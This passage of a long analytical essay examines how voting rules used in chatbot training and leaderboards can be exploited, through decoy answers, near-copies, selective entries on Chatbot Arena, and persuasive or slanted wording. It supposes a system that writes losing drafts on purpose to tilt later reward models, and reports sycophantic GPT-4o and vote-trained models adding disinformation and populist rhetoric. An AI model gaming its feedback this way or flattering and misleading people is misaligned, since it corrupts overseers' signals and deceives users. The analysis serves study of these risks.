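| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The averages are right, but the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. Training can then magnify the mistake. In an idealized version of chatbot training, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training follows it. If A and B start out equally likely, B becomes 1.4 times as likely as A when β is 1, and 21 times as likely when β is 10.

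In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use an example with the same structure, in which five people choose a color, and call the result counterintuitive. Still, one argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five annotators rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda rule favors widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. A developer might reasonably want the compromise, but C's effect on the result is harder to defend.

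### Adding an answer that can't win

Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the top score. Adding C makes B the winner, although C loses to both other options and no annotator has changed their mind about A or B. Whoever adds C has therefore chosen the winner. This exploits the vote by the definition in the first section, because B wins even though a majority prefers A.

C has this effect because B's supporters rank it between B and A, while A's supporters rank it last. B therefore beats C with every voter, but A beats C only with A's supporters. One such answer can overturn any majority for A smaller than two thirds. With *k* answers like C, the limit rises to (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so nine are enough to overturn a 90% majority.

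How often each answer appears also affects which one wins. If developers draw both answers in each comparison at random from a large pool of drafts, B scores higher than A when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and lower when C makes up less. A developer could therefore change the winner by sampling C more often, even with the same three answers and the same annotators.

### Majority verdicts and Nash learning

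Many developers reduce the labels on each pair of answers to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model, which changes the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks answers by how many two-way contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. If A beats both B and C, and B beats C, then A has the most wins whether or not C is on the list.

The Copeland rule always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, but in a majority cycle an extra option can still tilt the result. In the first section's cycle, policies A, B and C each win one contest. Adding policy D, which everyone ranks directly below C, gives B and C a second win each and leaves A with one.

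Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot by comparing answers instead of scoring them. It treats training as a game between two versions of the chatbot, where the goal is to give the answer people prefer. A separate model predicts how often people would prefer one version's answer to the other's. The aim of training is to find the version that does best against its strongest opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, a random choice among answers that no other choice beats on average.

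In the five-annotator example, the lottery always picks A, with or without C. In the three-policy cycle, it picks each policy a third of the time. Adding D doesn't change these probabilities. The lottery beats D by an average of two to one, so D gets no probability. In practice, developers also keep the chatbot close to its earlier behavior, so the result only approximates the lottery.

Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is. In the three-policy cycle, suppose a new version of C does as well as C against A and B, and people prefer it to C by even the smallest margin. The new version then takes all of C's one-third probability. This is harmless if the two versions mean the same thing.

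Nash learning therefore removes the particular trick of adding C, but a proposer who wants B can still get it by leaving out A.

### Ten versions of the same answer

The number of versions of an answer can affect how a standard reward model ranks it, even though that number isn't evidence about preferences. Adding copies of an answer does not always help it. If someone adds three rewordings of B to the five-annotator example, and people are evenly split between the versions, B's average win rate drops from 0.70 to 0.58, while A stays at 0.60 and takes the lead. Someone who wants B to win would do better to add copies of C.

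Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method is not robust to near-copies. They propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other candidate. Answers that are close together then share the weight of their region.

For example, suppose each point in a square is a possible answer. With candidates at three of the corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights hardly change. Reward model training then weights each comparison in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights.

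Procaccia and colleagues tested the idea with descriptions of Paris written by one of OpenAI's smaller models, which also simulated three types of annotator with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward, but it gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. The weighted model's rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how common it is in real training data.

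The weighting protects against adding copies, but not against adding C. If A, B and C represent equally large regions of the answer space, each family of near-copies gets a third of the weight, and B wins however many versions there are of each. The method can even help someone add a decoy, because a single answer far from all the others gets a large weight. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method also depends on how developers measure the distance between answers.

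### When the model can't score each answer separately

Real reward models calculate scores from an answer's features instead of storing a separate score for every answer, so changing one score usually changes others. An extra answer can therefore lead the model to reverse even a unanimous preference.

Suppose a reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. Every annotator prefers a 200-word answer to a 100-word answer, and prefers both to a 1,000-word answer. Two of the three comparisons favor the shorter answer, and they involve much larger differences in length, so the best fit penalizes length. The model then ranks the 100-word answer above the 200-word one, contrary to every annotator's preference. If the 1,000-word answer had not been included, the model would have ranked the other two correctly.

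A model that can represent a preferred length would not make this mistake. But Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that any method whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features will reverse a unanimous preference for some set of answers and annotators. They report that later work extended the theorem to more flexible models.

A model's features also determine which answers it can tell apart. Dong and colleagues show that adding features involves a tradeoff. A model with few features gives the same score to answers that people judge differently. More features let it separate those answers, but people's preferences among them may then form a cycle that no set of scores can fit. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Whoever chooses the features therefore influences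 how many options the model can distinguish, even if the list of answers stays the same.

### Could a system supply the losing answers itself?

In the simplest form of chatbot training, the chatbot cannot exploit the voting rule by influencing which options people compare, because developers finish fitting the reward model to human preferences between an earlier model's answers before they start training the chatbot.

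A chatbot can tilt the result when developers repeat the process and ask annotators to compare the latest chatbot's own drafts. If it often writes C, it raises B's reward in the next round. This could happen by accident, because the chatbot's habits affect the comparisons even if it knows nothing about voting rules.

Ordinary training works against it, however. C gets the lowest reward, so the chatbot learns to write it less often. Suppose the chatbot starts by writing A, B and C equally often, and each round of training multiplies an answer's share by twice its average win rate against the current mix:

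| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| 2 | 42% | 47% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 48% | 4% |
| 4 | 52% | 46% | 2% |

B leads at first, but it loses its advantage as C disappears, and A overtakes it in the fourth round. If the developers had kept using the reward model from the first round, B would have stayed ahead. Fresh comparisons therefore help protect the Condorcet winner from an answer like C, provided the system writes whatever earns it the most reward.

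A system whose goal was to make B win would instead have to keep C above a fifth of its drafts, despite the low reward for writing it, to influence a later reward model. It would also need to know how developers use the comparisons. Training would push it to stop writing C unless the training method gave it credit for the later effect. Neither Procaccia and colleagues nor Halpern and colleagues describe a system that has done this. In the Paris test, the researchers added the copies themselves.

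### Choosing which chatbots to enter

In one public case, companies rather than AI systems chose which options to put before voters. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks chatbots by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to its users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of its two-way contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

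"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested many versions of a model under code names and published only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if all versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

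The operator, Arena, replied that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, since a company that publishes its best score benefits from the noise. Margins of error of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so if a company tested 27 equally good versions, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average.

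Singh and colleagues had suggested larger gains from a simulation, which their paper puts at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. This implies less than half as much noise per version as in Cohere's test, which is plausible with that many votes. The objection to the simulation is sound, but a gain of 11 points can still matter, since the identical copies were only 17 points apart and four models ranked between them.

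Arena also argued that any provider may test several versions, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This defense is reasonable if voters really do prefer the chosen version and the public gets the same one. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was customized to appeal to voters and differed from the one the public got. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customized (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that the ordinary version did much worse on the leaderboard.

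Companies can also learn from the votes and prompts they collect. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising it from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test questions taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not measure how much a model would gain with human voters.

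### What the operator changed

In May 2025, LMArena (2025) announced that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added a broader "preliminary" tag for any model that had been tested anonymously. If the old votes still count, adding an equal number of new ones roughly halves the error from picking the best-scoring version.

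Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also addresses the Maverick problem. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard before its official release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. The more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps this rule, but the policy still falls short of what Singh and colleagues recommended:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
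|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results only to the company |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, with no published limit |
| List every model removed from the contests | Arena keeps a public list |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | The policy sets no such shares |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |

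According to its *FAQ*, Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, so it has a financial interest in these rules. The companies that would lose most from a strict limit on private testing are potential customers.

Arena also reweights the votes so that showing some models more often than others does not bias the scores, but the scores can still depend on which models are on the list. In the five-annotator example, B comes first even when all three pairs have equal weight, and removing C puts A first. The effect on Arena's rankings is probably much smaller, since a single score per model fits its votes fairly well.

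Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that removing an influential model can still reorder many of the others. They also looked for the smallest changes to the votes that would produce a new leader. In one Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting 5 or reversing 3 was enough.

These votes were carefully chosen, and changing a similar number at random hardly affected the rankings. A lead that depends on three votes is also close to a tie. Making one model overtake another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. Someone who can pick which votes to add or remove therefore has the most influence over contests that were already close, though being first may be worth a great deal to a company even when the lead is within the margin of error.

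## Can wording and persuasion win votes that the options alone would lose?

In 2016, Pennsylvania asked voters whether judges should have to retire at 75. The question didn't mention that judges already had to retire at 70, so someone who wanted to limit judges' time in office could have voted yes and extended it. Opponents called the wording "manifestly deceptive", and the dispute reached the state's Supreme Court. Franklin & Marshall Poll's *Ballot Initiatives* describes an experiment in which different wordings of the question drew different levels of support.

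The options were the same under every wording. A vote-trained system that writes statements or answers can influence votes through its wording even when someone else chooses the options, the voting order and the counting method.

### Frames, false claims and arguments

Framing changes how people judge an option by changing how it is described. Suppose a tax applies to one household in ten. "One household in ten will pay" and "nine households in ten will pay nothing" contain the same information but draw attention to different people. Saying that only one household in a hundred will pay would be a false claim, while an honest argument would add a true and relevant reason, such as what the money would buy. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which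 deceives them.

A false claim that decides the result meets the first section's definition of exploiting the vote, because informed voters would have rejected the winner. Leaving out a fact, as the Pennsylvania question did, can also meet the definition, because voters who learn the fact may change their votes. Winning votes with an honest argument does not meet it.

Pure framing is harder to classify. If the tax gets 55% of the vote under one description and 45% under the other, and voters have the same facts both times, giving them the facts won't settle which result to believe. The majority has no fixed preference for the system to override. Showing each description to a random half of the voters can show that the wording decided the outcome, but not which outcome was right.

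### Wording on the ballot

In 2019, Texas began requiring every school bond question to include the sentence "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE". The share of school bonds that passed fell by about 9 percentage points relative to other municipal bonds, which didn't need the sentence. The effect on individual votes may have been smaller, since a few percent of voters can decide a close election.

The Texas sentence is partly a frame and partly a claim. Property taxes pay for most school bonds, but the law requires the sentence regardless of the bond's details. D Magazine's *Why the Dallas ISD Bond Election Won’t Really Increase Property Taxes* (2020) discusses a bond that carried the sentence even though supporters said taxes would not go up.

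A vigorous campaign can weaken the effect of wording. In 2010, a court ordered changes to the wording of two California ballot questions, but Fresno County kept the old versions. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* compares the county with the rest of the state. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about the allocation of tax revenue, but had no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, a heavily contested attempt to overturn the state's global-warming law. This evidence is weak because it relies on a single county, whose voters may have differed from other Californians in other ways.

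Survey experiments mostly support the same idea. In one on ballot language, wording had much less effect when participants learned which prominent interest groups had endorsed the measure. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) studied a heated Swiss referendum on immigration and found that frames mostly reinforced people's existing party loyalties, whichever side the frame favored. But *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions* reports strong wording effects even on a hotly contested issue that voters understood fairly well.

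So competing messages often protect voters, but not reliably. Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually lack even this protection, because nobody campaigns for the other answer.

### Two descriptions of the same candidate

El and Zou's election experiment tested the effect of wording almost in isolation. The prompt told the simulated voters that two candidates were running, but both statements in each contest described the same real politician, so any lead came from the wording.

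El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. They used both methods from the first section. One trains only on winning statements, and the other also trains on the voters' comments. They then ran the trained models against the untrained ones on 1,024 new candidates. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the candidate's biography.

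Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the statements. It counted a statement as disinformation if the statement contained any number or quantitative claim that was not in the prompt, and as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people".

| Model and training | Votes against untrained version | Disinformation, before and after | Populism, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
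| Qwen, winning statements | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Qwen, statements and comments | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Llama, winning statements | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Llama, statements and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 4.9-point gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these numbers come from different models. The 4.9-point gain is Llama's, and the training that produced it increased disinformation by 26.2% and populist rhetoric by 8.5%. The increases in the abstract are Qwen's, from training that raised its vote share by only 2.4 points. The abstract that El and Zou published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same mismatch.

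The percentage increases are also measured from low starting rates. Qwen's 22.3% rise means about 71 of 1,024 statements contained an added number, up from 58 before training. If the statements are independent, a difference of 13 is only slightly more than one standard error, so chance could explain any single row of the table. But the rise appears in all four rows, so chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern.

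A second version of the experiment gives more reason for caution. The original personas included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so El and Zou repeated everything with voters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained more votes from this audience, between 4.0 and 7.1 points. Populism rose by an average of 19.3%, but disinformation did not rise on average. The untrained Qwen model's disinformation rate was about 6.6% in this version and 5.7% in the first, so the rate can vary by almost a percentage point without any training.

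El and Zou conclude that the rise in populism is robust, while the rise in disinformation depends on the audience. That seems right, and it means a system can win more votes without inventing facts.

### What won the votes?

Invented numbers can explain only a small part of the gain. Even if a statement with an added number always won unanimously against one without, the numbers would raise the trained Llama model's vote share by less than 0.7 points, because it added them only 1.3 percentage points more often than the untrained model. Under the same assumption, populist phrases would add about one point. More than three points of Llama's 4.9-point gain must then have come from changes in wording that neither check measures. One possibility is length, which affected how people ranked the Habermas machine's statements.

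El and Zou's example of populism shows why such changes are hard to police. An untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution". After training, the statement described the candidate as opposing the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new version adds an enemy and a threat but no checkable number. The disinformation check would miss this change, along with any false claim that doesn't contain a number, but it would flag a true statistic that the model had memorized from elsewhere.

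GPT-4o-mini played every voter in these elections. El and Zou did test sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Simulated customers had preferred it at nearly the same rate (55.9%). This makes it plausible that some of the election gain would carry over to people. But real voters may already know the candidate, and they hear from opponents who can point out a false claim.

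El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, and OpenAI's training service rejected the job. That safeguard doesn't cover models like Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download and train.

### When real users give the ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behavior partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting such behavior.

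The decision to release the update also relied on something like a vote. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used it. The users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' feedback, which it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

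It isn't clear how much of the problem the ratings caused. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Still, real users approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew a few days later. The model won their approval by agreeing with them, without needing any control over the options.

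People may also give better ratings to a system that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Participants rated the chatbots that promoted it as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked it, so training on these ratings would reward the misleading chatbots.

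The researchers had permitted the models to lie, so the experiment measures what the models can do rather than their default behavior. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the change in belief.

### What a conversation can do

A chatbot can answer a voter's objections, which a campaign statement can't. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

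Talking to AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than chatting about a neutral topic did. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters lost despite having chosen the issues, researched them and competed for cash prizes. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

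Suppose 40% of voters favor a proposal and 60% oppose it. If every voter had such a conversation and no supporter changed sides, support would rise to about 69% with an AI persuader and to between 54% and 60% with a human one, enough to win in either case. But the persuader would have to reach every voter, with nobody arguing for the other side.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to the amount of information AI can deliver. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups they compared, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with people's sense that the persuader had lied (*r* = 0.05). If voters can't tell true claims from false ones, rewarding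 a system for votes does little to favor true claims.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A vote held right after the conversation would therefore count a lot of support that wouldn't last, and the decision might stay in force long after that support had gone.

Other experiments find smaller effects that still compare well with ordinary campaigning. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, conversations of about six minutes moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

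Written messages can persuade people without any conversation. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports an experiment in which short policy messages changed Americans' views by almost 10 points. Labeling the messages as AI-generated made no difference, even though most participants believed the label.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these studies made sure that people encountered the argument, which may not happen in ordinary life. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong results from studies have not translated into persuasion in the real world.

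Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They built a chatbot, gave registered voters four weeks to get used to it, and then divided 3,160 of them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The others used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

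The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote on a hypothetical ballot. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the covert argument, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings for it. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it. Low exposure explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. The passages that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to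 keep using it.

Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, so a company willing to train a model for persuasion might achieve more. Their result is still good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could easily change an electorate's mind without anyone noticing.

It is much less reassuring about vote-trained systems, because people usually have to read a system's text before they vote on it. Annotators read both answers, and participants in a Habermas machine session read the statements they rank. They are therefore more like the people in the open conversation, though a short statement would probably persuade them less than a conversation would.

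Ratings of a chatbot's everyday replies may discourage open argument. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and had the chatbot answer them again under instructions to persuade openly. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored the original covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. A system rewarded for such ratings might learn to agree with users or express its opinions subtly instead of arguing openly.

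### Is wording a stronger lever than the agenda?

Current systems are probably more likely to win votes through wording than through a long series of proposals, mainly because their training rewards it. In El and Zou's experiment, a more appealing sentence won votes immediately, and the training made similar sentences more likely. A long series of proposals would succeed only at the end, too late for that kind of training to reward it. Many systems also control their words but not the list of options.

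A better description might also let a rival beat a Condorcet winner in a direct vote, which agenda control can't do. An advantage of 4.9 points is enough to reverse a defeat by 46% to 54%, and a shift of 21 points would reverse one by 30% to 70%.

However, agenda control can overcome much larger majorities than wording can. In the four-policy example, an agenda setter could get a policy that every voter liked less than the status quo, without changing anyone's mind. To get the same result, wording would have to persuade at least half of the voters to vote against their own ranking. Opponents can also answer an argument or correct a false claim without any formal power, but voters can't choose an option that isn't on the ballot. Hackenburg and colleagues and Velez and colleagues let only one side argue with each person, so their results don't show how persuasive an AI would be if an equally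 capable AI argued for the other side.

A person or system that controlled both the agenda and the persuasion would be more dangerous than one that controlled only one of them. In the triangle example, voter 2 might ignore the tiny gain that the first proposal offers her until a chatbot gives her a dozen reasons to care about it. The setter needs her enthusiasm to last only until she votes, so it wouldn't matter if it faded within months.

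## Which changes make the vote a safer target, and what would still be wrong with it?

A developer can protect a vote by changing who writes the options, which rivals they face, who votes and when, or how large a majority a proposal needs. Most of these changes block one way of exploiting the vote but leave others open, and some give the power to someone else. Even a vote that nobody exploits can approve a policy that does far more harm than good.

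### Taking the agenda away from the system

The most direct fix is to let the system write proposals while people, or a fixed procedure, decide which ones reach the ballot, in what order, and when voting stops. This prevents the system from planning a long sequence of proposals or picking a weak rival. It does not prevent false claims or slanted wording.

Whoever takes over the agenda also gets its power. Choosing the pairings at random avoids giving that power to anyone, but if the system wrote every draft, it can still write ten versions of the option it favors and one weak version of each alternative. Some options therefore have to come from elsewhere. This makes the system less useful, because its main value is in finding proposals that nobody had thought of.

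A less demanding rule would be to publish the discarded drafts and let voters put one back on the ballot, but checking the drafts would still take effort. If the Habermas machine samples 16 drafts for each of the four statements that a group ranks, and each draft is as long as the machine's average statement, a participant would have to read about 8,000 words to check them all.

### Letting others make proposals

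Allowing rival proposals removes the power to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the school budget example, voters accepted 79 because the only alternative was a fallback of 20. If someone else can propose 50, then 50 beats both 79 and 20.

The rival must have different goals from the system it competes with. Eavey's duplicate bureau had the same goals as the original, and a second copy of the same AI system might too. Under a rule that ranks options by average vote share, a system could also enter a "rival" that serves only as a decoy.

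Open proposals work less well when people are dividing something. If the chairperson, who has 34 of the 100 coins, proposes (66, 34, 0), voter 3 can answer with (0, 35, 65), which beats both that proposal and the original division by two to one. The power has passed to whoever proposes last. Ending the vote at a random time would stop anyone from planning to be last, but the result would depend partly on luck.

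### A last vote against the starting point

If the winner must also beat the original status quo, a long chain of proposals gains the setter little, as the yolk bounds showed. This requirement also limits the chairperson in the coin example. She can no longer get 99 coins, because voters 2 and 3 both prefer the original division. But she can still get 66 by giving voter 2 one coin more than before and voter 3 nothing.

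The extra vote adds little work, but it does not help when the fallback is bad. In Oregon's school referendums, voters were already choosing between a proposal and the fallback.

Developers also have to compare every version of a system against the same opponent, such as the first version or a familiar human-made rule. If each new version faces only the previous one, the comparison can't detect a gradual drift toward something voters like less than what they started with. A fixed opponent would catch it.

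### Testing on fresh human voters

A system can learn the quirks of its simulated voters, or of a small panel, and win votes it would not win from anyone else. Testing it on people whose votes were not used in training can reveal this. In the most unequal condition of the investment game, the system won narrowly among simulated voters but probably lost among real people outside the training set.

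Such tests need many people. If votes are independent, a true vote share of 54% needs about 625 votes to be two standard errors above an even split, and a share of 51% needs about 10,000. Each alternative needs its own contest. If developers use the test to choose among many versions, they need another set of voters to measure the one they chose, because the highest score in a group is usually too high, as with the best of 27 Arena scores.

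New voters may also miss the same false claims as the old ones. The test should therefore correct any false claims and supply any missing facts for half of the voters before they vote. The difference between the two halves' votes estimates how many votes the system won by misinforming people.

### Voting after people have lived with the result

Holding the vote after people have tried a policy lets them judge what it did instead of what its author promised, as the players in the investment game could. The delay also gives persuasion time to fade, and most of it faded within months in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

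But if a town builds a dam, a later vote can't undo the flooding of the valley. Those who suffered most may have moved away before the vote, and the people who remain have tried only one of the options. Different towns could try different policies, as long as the towns are similar enough to compare.

The trial also has to be long enough for problems to show. OpenAI's users tried the flattering version of GPT-4o and liked it. A system with its own goal could also behave well until the vote and then change. Repeating the vote at unannounced times would make that harder, but no result would be final.

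### Requiring more than a majority

Another repair is to require a larger share of the vote to replace the status quo. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) gives the share needed to guarantee that some policy is stable, meaning that no proposal can win enough votes to replace it. If policies have *d* dimensions and each voter's preferences are continuous and convex (roughly, a voter who prefers each of two policies to a third also prefers any blend of the two to the third), the share must exceed *d*/(*d* + 1).

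Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, explain the worst case. In two dimensions, it has three voters at the corners of a triangle. If the current policy is outside the triangle, moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to everyone. If it is inside, moving it straight toward one side brings it closer to the two voters at the ends of that side. Two thirds of the voters can therefore always agree on a change. In ten dimensions, the same construction has 11 voters, and ten of them can always agree.

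Greenberg found that for a fixed list of *T* options, the required share must exceed (*T* − 1)/*T*. With three options, this threshold is two thirds, which is the size of each majority in the three-policy cycle. With 100 machine-written drafts, it is 99%.

Much smaller majorities are enough if voters are similar enough in a particular sense. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, proved that a 64% rule then eliminates all majority cycles. If voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points, it is enough for those points to form one broad mass rather than separate camps. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, relaxed the conditions and showed that the average voter's favorite policy is then unbeatable under a 64% rule.

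If voters' ideal points are spread evenly across a *d*-dimensional region without dents or holes, and the current policy is at their average position, the exact limit on a challenger's vote share is 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))^*d*. In two dimensions, the worst region is a triangle. A straight line separates any challenger's supporters from the average position, so they can't outnumber the voters on the larger side of a parallel line through that position. The most uneven split comes from a line parallel to one side of the triangle. It cuts off a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the voters and leaves 5/9 on the other side, so no challenger can win more than 5/9 of the votes.

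| Dimensions | Greenberg's threshold | Caplin and Nalebuff's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 63.2% |

The last figure is 1 − 1/*e*, which explains the 64%. But a 64% rule fails in the case Tovey warned about, where three equal camps sit at the corners of a triangle, because any two camps together have 66.7% of the votes. A developer would have to check how opinions are distributed before relying on the rule.

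Constitutions and corporate charters rarely require a majority of more than about 70%, even though political platforms cover dozens of issues. Crès and Ünver suggest that such majorities are enough because ideology ties issues together, so candidates compete in only a few dimensions. In their model, linking the issues at random turned the worst case into one where an ordinary majority is almost enough. A system that assembles policy packages from scratch can ignore such ties, for example by combining a road for one town with a tax cut for another, so restraining it may take a larger majority than human institutions have needed.

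### The price of a supermajority

Two earlier examples show the effect of requiring larger majorities. In one, voters' ideal budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the fallback is 20, and the setter wants as much spending as possible. In the other, the chairperson starts with 34 of the 100 coins.

| Rule | Largest budget that can pass | Most coins the chairperson can get |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Just under 80 | 99 |
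| Simple majority, with a last vote against the starting point | Just under 80 | 66 |
| At least 64% | 52 | 99 |
| More than two thirds | Just under 47 | 34 |
| More than 10/11 | 20 (no increase passes) | 34 |

In the budget example, a 64% rule prevents cycles and also limits what the setter can extract with a threat. To pass a budget, the setter has to satisfy a voter who wants 36 instead of one who wants 50.

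Under the strictest rule, however, the budget stays at 20 although 80% of voters want more. Crès and Tvede see this as the weakness of Greenberg's solution, because when there are many issues, almost everyone has to agree before anything can change. The danger is worse if the system's goal is to keep a bad policy in force, because it then has to win over only a little more than 36% of voters under a 64% rule, and 1 in 11 under the strictest rule in the table.

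Supermajority rules also violate May's neutrality condition by favoring the status quo. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* responds that this preference needs a justification but can have one. A good justification might be that a change would be hard to undo. It is difficult to think of a reason to favor the status quo for a chatbot's answers, where it may be whatever an earlier model wrote.

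### What a fair majority can still approve

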